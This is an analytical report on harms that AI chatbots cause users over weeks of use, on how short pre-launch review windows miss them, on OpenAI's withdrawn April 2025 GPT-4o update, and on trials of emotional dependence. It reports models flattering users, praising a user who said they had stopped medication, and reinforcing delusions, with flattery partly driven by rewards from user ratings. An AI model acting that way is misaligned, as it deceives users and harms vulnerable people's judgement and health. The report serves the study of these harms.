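# Harms to AI users that appear only after weeks of use, and what staged release can show about them

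## Harms that build up over weeks, and the checks made before a launch

A longitudinal harm is harm to a user that arises, or becomes detectable, only through repeated use over weeks or longer. Researchers now apply the idea to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models. People use these chatbots for help with work, personal conflicts and health, sometimes daily for months. Some users are seriously harmed, becoming dependent on the chatbot or losing touch with reality while it encourages them. Developers test each new model before releasing it, but those tests last days or weeks and may end before a slow harm begins.

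*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines "longitudinal effects" a little more loosely, as impacts that grow stronger, or first appear, with continued use. This includes effects that are plain on the first day and then get worse. The stricter definition excludes them, which suits test planning because testers can catch those effects on the first day.

### One bad reply, many acceptable replies, and late discovery

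If a user asks whether to stop taking a psychiatric medicine and the chatbot tells them to stop tonight, the harm comes from that one reply, so a tester who sends the same question before launch has a fair chance of catching it.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) illustrate a harm that is harder to catch. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so a reviewer could read every reply and pass them all. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account and fits its reassurance to the explanations this user accepts, and the user may find it increasingly hard to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues do not report that this happened to anyone.

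A harm can also start early and go unnoticed at first. If a user begins turning down friends' invitations in the first week with a chatbot, but researchers don't ask about friends until week four, their data will show a harm at four weeks only because that is when they first asked. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 may be a real example of a harm that started early and was noticed late.

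Slow accumulation is easy to confuse with late discovery, because in both cases the harm may be found only after a month. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on press accounts in which families describe weeks of withdrawal, lost sleep, and growing reliance and grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts are good evidence that the harm can become severe over weeks. But the families pieced them together afterwards, and presumably nobody was measuring anything in the first week, so they are weak evidence about when a careful observer could first have seen the harm.

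### The main kinds of harm

Three kinds of harm come up most often. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot emotionally and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot confirms or elaborates on a user's fixed, false belief. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user without good reason. It can harm the user's judgement. For example, someone who hears after every quarrel that they were right may stop apologising. Researchers also study loss of skill as a harm of this kind, such as when people get out of practice at reasoning because they leave it to a chatbot.

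Mitchell and colleagues sort ten effects into four groups, and for each they give a reason why it takes time.

| Group | Effect | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | One-sided emotional attachment | The bond strengthens as the system remembers earlier conversations |
| Socio-affective | Emotional dependence, with less time for other people | It surfaces only under sustained use, and social habits shift |
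| Cognitive | Loss of skill | Skills fade through lack of practice, which no single session shows |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance and misplaced trust | Trust drifts as habit grows |
| Epistemic | Delusion reinforcement | Risk rises with accumulated context; models handle the same content safely in brief exchanges |
| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Tiny shifts compound over many sessions |
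| Epistemic | Persuasion across sessions | Thinly spread pressure escapes detectors that read one session at a time |
| Epistemic | Drift in values and goals | It shows only over the time in which people develop |
| Clinical | New or worsened mental-health problems | Onset and escalation show only across a series of conversations |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | Use climbs in rate and degree |

None of the ten reasons includes a number of weeks, and a harm that takes weeks to appear in real life does not always take weeks to test for. A skill fades because the person goes without practice, and a tester can't speed that up. With delusions, part of what builds up is the conversation history that the model reads before it answers, and a tester might assemble a long history in an afternoon.

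Heavy use alone does not prove harm. Li and colleagues point to research in which people who used AI companions over a week felt temporarily less lonely after using them. They argue that assessors must first name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use. They also warn that if someone grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true.

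### Exposure and latency

Exposure is how much a person has used a system. It has an intensity (minutes of use a day and how the model behaves in that time) and a duration in weeks. The same total exposure can mean very different things. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of a mental-health struggle ten times. This may be curiosity if it all happens in one conversation, but may point to a more dangerous pattern if it is spread over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same.

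Latency is the time from first exposure until a harm can be detected. It depends on both the person and the instrument. A weekly questionnaire, for example, cannot measure a latency of two days. A developer cannot make up for a short observation period by watching more people. A user-week is one user observed for one week, so a company that follows 100,000 new users for seven days collects 100,000 user-weeks but observes nobody's second week. A sample that large helps detect rare harms, but it cannot show harms that take longer than a week to appear.

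### What the usual checks observe

Automated tests send a model large numbers of prompts and score the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a typical set of these tests. The single-prompt tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the score is the share of replies that do not help with the harm. For longer conversations, in-house experts write a persona, aims and tactics for a synthetic user, which an older Claude model then simulates. Anthropic grades whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

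In the tests on suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds) answered 99.3% of single risky prompts harmlessly, but behaved appropriately in only 60% of the longer conversations, give or take 14 points. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat product, the figure for conversations rose to 94%. The longer test is harder by design, so length cannot explain the whole gap. Still, Anthropic's reviewers noticed across several policy areas that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. A check before launch can evidently detect some deterioration within a conversation, but it cannot detect a change in the user, because a program plays the user.

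OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to real use. OpenAI took conversations that people had held with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled those replies for disallowed content. From this, OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the users were all writing to the old model, the test can't detect whether a month with the new one would leave them more isolated.

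In red teaming, people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests. Such work measures what a determined attacker can extract, so it can miss harm to a lonely person who simply talks to a chatbot every evening.

Outside experts have also mostly tested for risks other than harms that build up over weeks. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates leading models, concentrated on capabilities when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government's pre-release tests are voluntary and measure hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven most important things to know about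 the launch, including cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment and safer replies in high-risk conversations. None of the seven concerns how weeks of use affect a user.

The remaining check is the A/B test, in which a developer randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Unlike the other checks, it involves real people who can change over time. But the tests are usually short, and developers judge them by ratings and usage. Anderson and colleagues object that nearly every such optimisation loop centres on engagement-like measures. Usage is a misleading measure when the harm is emotional dependence, because users who come to need the chatbot return more often, which makes the version that caused the dependence look better.

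### How long the checks last

The review window is the time between a model being ready to test and its release to the public. The best public record of this window covers outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods reported in developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table draws on that list, except for the last row, which comes from Anthropic's system card. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and Apollo Research and SecureBio are outside evaluators.

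| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
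| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks to test a model. The shortage of time already hurts tests that need no human subjects. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

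Official expectations are somewhat higher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A US executive order calls for government access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, down from 90, according to R&D World. Practice has not moved steadily toward these expectations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

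These figures understate the full window, since a developer's own staff can begin testing earlier and many models have no published duration. Longer windows are possible. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. A four-week trial with volunteers would have fit within that delay.

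A developer can also gain time through staged release, which means giving a model to successively larger groups of users and deciding before each step whether to go ahead. Companies already do a version of this for other reasons. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". When a step lasts only days, the next group joins before anyone in the first group has reached a third week of use.

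### The argument against review before launch

Put together, these facts suggest an argument that review before launch is the wrong place to look for longitudinal harm:

1. Some harms to users appear only after weeks of use.
2. Review windows are shorter than that.
3. Nothing that testers can measure or simulate earlier substitutes for the weeks.
4. Therefore review before launch cannot observe these harms.

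The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the first premise is less secure than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues list controlled studies of chatbot users that ran for between three and twelve weeks. Researchers chose those lengths in advance, so they don't show how long the harms take to appear. A study that first measures an outcome at week four and finds harm shows only that the harm appeared within four weeks.

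The second premise describes what companies currently do. A developer that can wait six weeks for better security can also wait six weeks for other reasons. The delay would have real drawbacks, though, and a harm that takes six months to appear would still go undetected.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. It fails for a given harm if an early measure reliably predicts the later outcome, or if testers can create the dangerous condition quickly, as they perhaps can with a long conversation history. The premise may well fail for delusion reinforcement and hold for loss of skill, so the argument must be judged separately for each harm. The word "observe" is also imprecise. A reviewer who finds before launch that a model flatters everyone has observed a likely cause of damage to users' judgement, though not the damage itself, and that may be enough to delay the release.

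## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and followed it on 2 May with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which contains far more about training and testing. Both are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and journalists who later interviewed its staff heard a somewhat different account.

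### From rollout to withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. An entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* that day listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The entry did not mention praise or agreement.

Users complained immediately. On the Friday, an X user wrote that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). Other users posted screenshots, including one exchange in which the model told a user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, as described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*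 (2025). Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The screenshots are good evidence of how the model behaved but poor evidence that it had hurt anyone, because some of these users were baiting it.

OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which takes effect without retraining. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison added a correction after OpenAI confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem.

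On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The public therefore had the update for about five days at most. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

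### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

OpenAI shapes a chat model in two steps after its basic training. First, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which may reflect whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) or whether users like it. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

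Signals based on what people like usually come from comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the standard method. Human labellers rank replies to the same prompt, and researchers use the rankings to fit a function that gives each pair of prompt and reply a single score. The developer then trains the model to get higher scores without moving too far from a fixed earlier version. If labellers tend to prefer replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief, the function will reward such replies.

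The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published how much weight each signal had, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal alone favors the candid reply, but an equal average of the two signals favors the flattering one, 0.75 to 0.65.

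| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| One fifth | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| Two fifths | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The switch happens at a weight of one third, although the main signal scores both replies as before. Separate tests can therefore mislead. If two teams each propose a new signal that takes a fifth of the weight and favours flattery to this degree, each proposal passes when tested alone, but the two together make the model flatter users. OpenAI's engineers test many adjustments independently and then combine them, and the company's early assessment was that changes which had looked beneficial individually may together have tipped the model toward flattery.

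Ratings favour agreeable replies partly because people often give them before they see how the advice turns out. A user who is told that a business plan is excellent can press thumbs-up at once, and the rating stays positive even if the business fails six months later. A thumbs-down is more useful because it usually means something went wrong. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

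This kind of training may not have been new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the thumbs data for years, had apparently not used it this way before. But people involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, as reported in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. If so, users' immediate preferences were shaping the model well before April, and removing one update would not have removed their influence.

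Memory may also have contributed. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. A tester with a new account could miss this effect because the account lacks the stored memories that may build up over months of use.

### Why the checks did not stop it

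OpenAI's second account describes the checks it ran on updates at the time. The table lists four of them, with the result of each in this case.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious use, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
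| Expert "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI later admitted that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they could show little about whether a model was too agreeable to ordinary users. OpenAI also measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and does not mention any in its account of this update.

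The A/B test may well have helped OpenAI choose the most flattering of several acceptable candidates. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the company tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on real users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Flattery can raise both measures.

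OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees gave a more damaging account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers' formal feedback never used the word "sycophancy". But if the employees are right, the company had a specific warning about the problem before launch.

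Nobody disputes how OpenAI decided to launch the update. The numbers were favourable, but its testers had subjective doubts, and OpenAI launched because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's launch process did not include a sycophancy score, which might have given the doubters numerical evidence. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring (the model's habit of echoing the user) but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, because the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law points to two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone can download.

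In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have run such tests but also asks what they would have shown. A score can only block a launch if someone has decided what score is too high. OpenAI would probably have compared HH with the version already in ChatGPT, and if that version was sycophantic too, the difference might have looked tolerable.

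### Whether a longer test would have helped

Altman accepted the complaint about flattery on the day the rollout finished, and some staff had noticed the problem before the rollout started. People could see the flattery in a handful of conversations, so the review window was long enough to observe it. OpenAI failed because it had no measure of the behaviour and then overruled the people who had noticed it. The case is therefore a poor example of a harm that no review before launch could have caught, although it looks like one because it involved a popular chatbot that pleased its users too much.

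Another month of A/B testing might have changed the decision if users had grown tired of constant praise and given lower ratings, which is one way to read OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. This is a guess, because the company has published no ratings over time. Another month of the same measures could just as easily have shown more approval and more daily visits.

OpenAI judged the trial by aggregate figures from a small group of users. After the public launch, hundreds of millions of people had the model, and those who disliked it could describe what was wrong and compare screenshots. OpenAI could probably have obtained much of the same information sooner by reading a sample of the trial conversations with sycophancy in mind.

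Sycophancy in other models may take longer to discover, because GPT-4o's flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by VentureBeat, said that GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that praised people more selectively might please the same users without producing replies that people would share to mock.

### The months before and after the update

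OpenAI restored GG, the version from 27 March, and described it as more balanced. But Fortune reported that Altman had complained on 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI lists only one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August, an adjustment to the instructions for generating images. So GG was apparently the default for about four months, except for the few days when HH replaced it.

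Four months is long enough for slow harms to appear that could hardly appear in a five-day release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH cannot explain all of these harms, because some began before its release. In March, Altman and other executives were already receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with the chatbot that month and killed himself in April.

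These cases are serious evidence that some people were harmed while using the model, but they can't show how often the model caused the harm. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to To Vima. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The list also leaves out everyone who never came forward, and it has no comparison group.

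OpenAI was better placed to find out, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The A/B test had given different versions to different users, so the company could have compared the groups a month later by asking about their sleep, their friendships or how much they relied on the chatbot. Neither of its accounts mentions any such follow-up. The rollback ended users' exposure to HH but could not show what HH had done to them, and it returned them to a model whose effects nobody had measured either.

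### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, steer training away from sycophancy and let more people try models before release. The second account was more specific. OpenAI undertook to:

- treat problems with behaviour, including personality, deception and reliability, as grounds to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is only indirect or qualitative
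- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- run an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, with users who want to give direct feedback
- give more weight to hands-on testing and improve both its offline and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first two promises address the failures of April. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary on the second account, argues that OpenAI should go further and let its expert testers block a launch unless someone can persuade them to approve it. It also points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal, so a cause of the problem could remain even if the company got better at detecting sycophancy.

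OpenAI's promises are less useful for catching harms that take weeks to appear. The company did not say how long an alpha phase would last or whether it would include a comparison group. People who volunteer to give feedback may also not resemble the lonely or unwell users who are most at risk. Long-term satisfaction is a more relevant measure, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

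Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI kept its promises. When Georgetown Law reviewed the matter in July 2025, the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification. A later episode is mildly encouraging, since OpenAI had a measure in place and acted on it. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

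The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Those records may show who approved HH, which OpenAI has never said publicly, and how much the figures on returning users influenced the decision.

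## Trials of emotional dependence

A month before the April update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published the kind of trial that could have shown what HH was doing to its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for 28 days and measured their loneliness and dependence. Other teams have since run larger trials or used better comparison groups. Some found that people became lonelier, some found that they became less lonely, and others found no change. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared the chatbot with and when they measured the effects.

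### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Each of the nine groups had about 109 people, who were asked to use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers used questionnaires to track four outcomes, most of which recur in later studies.

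| Outcome | Questionnaire | What people report |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, often in short versions with 3 or 8 questions | How often they lack companionship or feel left out or isolated |
| Contact with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | How many relatives and friends they see, confide in or could ask for help |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, adapted from dependence on a person | Longing, loss of autonomy and distress |
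| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use, such as failing to cut down |

None of these scales gives a diagnosis, and a person can score high on one and low on another. Someone who relies on a chatbot every night, for example, may feel less lonely as a result. Researchers can use loneliness scales to compare chatbot users with non-users, but questions about dependence on a chatbot make little sense to people who don't use one.

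Researchers usually report changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

The trial's reported results changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used a voice chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. They also reported that personal topics slightly raised loneliness but tended to lower dependence. In the October revision, they found no significant effect of either the type of chatbot or the topic.

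Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the same trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and their analysis suggests why the earlier result is weak. They link voice to better well-being after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it after the researchers had randomly assigned them a version. People who speak with the chatbot for twenty minutes may differ from people who type for twenty minutes, so comparing them partly undoes the random assignment.

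The October revision kept one finding from March, that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot version and the topic but not the time spent, so this link does not show that heavy use caused the harm. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more, and a loneliness score from the first day would not reflect the breakup. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign usage time, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for forty.

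The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If loneliness fell across all nine groups, the cause could be the chatbot, the season or the attention of taking part in a study. If all nine conditions made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would show no difference. The October result therefore shows that these voices and topics made no detectable difference over four weeks, but not that using ChatGPT for four weeks is harmless.

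Exposure in the trial was also light. Phang and colleagues counted 31,857 conversations, or about 1.2 per person per day. To study heavier users, they used automated classifiers to label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, for example as showing signs of dependence. For three months, they also followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for live spoken conversation. These users had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, and the researchers compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

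The classifiers generally detected more emotional content among the heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. A survey with 4,076 responses found smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend.

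Three months is long for a study of this kind, but the design limits what it can show. The researchers picked people on a day when they were using the chatbot unusually heavily, so their use would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing about them had changed. The researchers also surveyed them only once, in November 2024, so the survey could not show whether anyone had grown lonelier or more dependent since they started using the chatbot.

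### A change in whom people want to talk to

A later analysis of the same 981 people did find a change over the month. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Daily conversations shifted this preference from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. A loneliness questionnaire would not detect this change in someone who still had plenty of company but had begun to confide in people less.

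Shi and colleagues also tested how quickly the preference can change. In two experiments, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience. Those who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted one at the start.

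A preference can begin to shift within five minutes, while a month of use produced no detectable differences in loneliness between the groups in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The preference might therefore be an early signal that helps predict a later outcome, but nobody has yet shown that it is. The shift also may not be harmful, since people come to prefer things that are good for them, and a person who finds it easier to raise a problem with an AI may go on to raise it with a friend.

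### Liking less and wanting more

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most detailed trial of how attachment develops from week to week. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They added a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the model's internal activity to make it warmer, or subtracted it to make the model colder. The warmest versions joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user. The coldest were formal and avoided any hint of a relationship.

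The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

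Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together, and dependence can develop when they stop doing so. After each session, participants rated how engaging their model was on a 100-point scale. In the first session, the warm, relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm models and grown fonder of the cold ones. A developer that collects ratings only after first conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm model later.

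Wanting followed a different pattern. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Those who had used warm versions also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future.

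Participants' sadness increased mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. This may be a sign of dependence. But it may also mean that the approaching end of the trial mattered more than the number of weeks, and that a two-week trial would have produced a similar rise in its second week. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants different end dates.

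Kirk and colleagues sorted individual participants into four profiles by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. They found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as signals of dependency formation. The 23% is a poor estimate of how many users become dependent, because the four profiles cover everyone, including people whose ratings hardly moved, and random drift alone would put roughly a quarter of participants in each. The sadness of the last week probably also pushed some people into the dependency profile.

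The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because people with cold models also faced the end of the trial. Kirk and colleagues expressed the difference between the groups as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to be harmed. It equals one divided by the difference in risk between the two groups.

About one more person would show the dependency profile for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or about 43 more per 1,000. The increase was the same for emotional conversations compared with political ones. For a warm model combined with emotional topics, which is closer to how people use a companion app, it was one more person for every 11, or about 91 more per 1,000.

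The evidence for the first figure is modest, since the researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. The evidence for the combined figure is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. In both cases, harm was inferred from a pattern in questionnaire answers over four weeks, and nobody has checked whether these people were struggling to stop using chatbots six months later.

Warm models had no measurable effect on psychosocial health, which here covers depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and contact with people. The estimated difference in emotional health between warm and cold models was zero, and a difference larger than about 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. The topic mattered slightly more, as people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

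The 1,506 people who had a single session are an imperfect substitute for the missing control group. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start, and comparing them can suggest an effect of repeated use but can't prove one. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that emotional conversations with AI may waste time that could have gone to something better, and may do no direct harm. They also found that people were about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the model after a month as after one session.

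Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model and weaker with the warmest. Developers therefore may not be able to shorten a trial by exaggerating a model's warmth, as toxicologists sometimes shorten an experiment by raising the dose. In a one-week trial, the exaggerated warmth may annoy people and cause less attachment than the real product would. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that caused the most attachment.

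### Trials with a group that has no assigned chatbot

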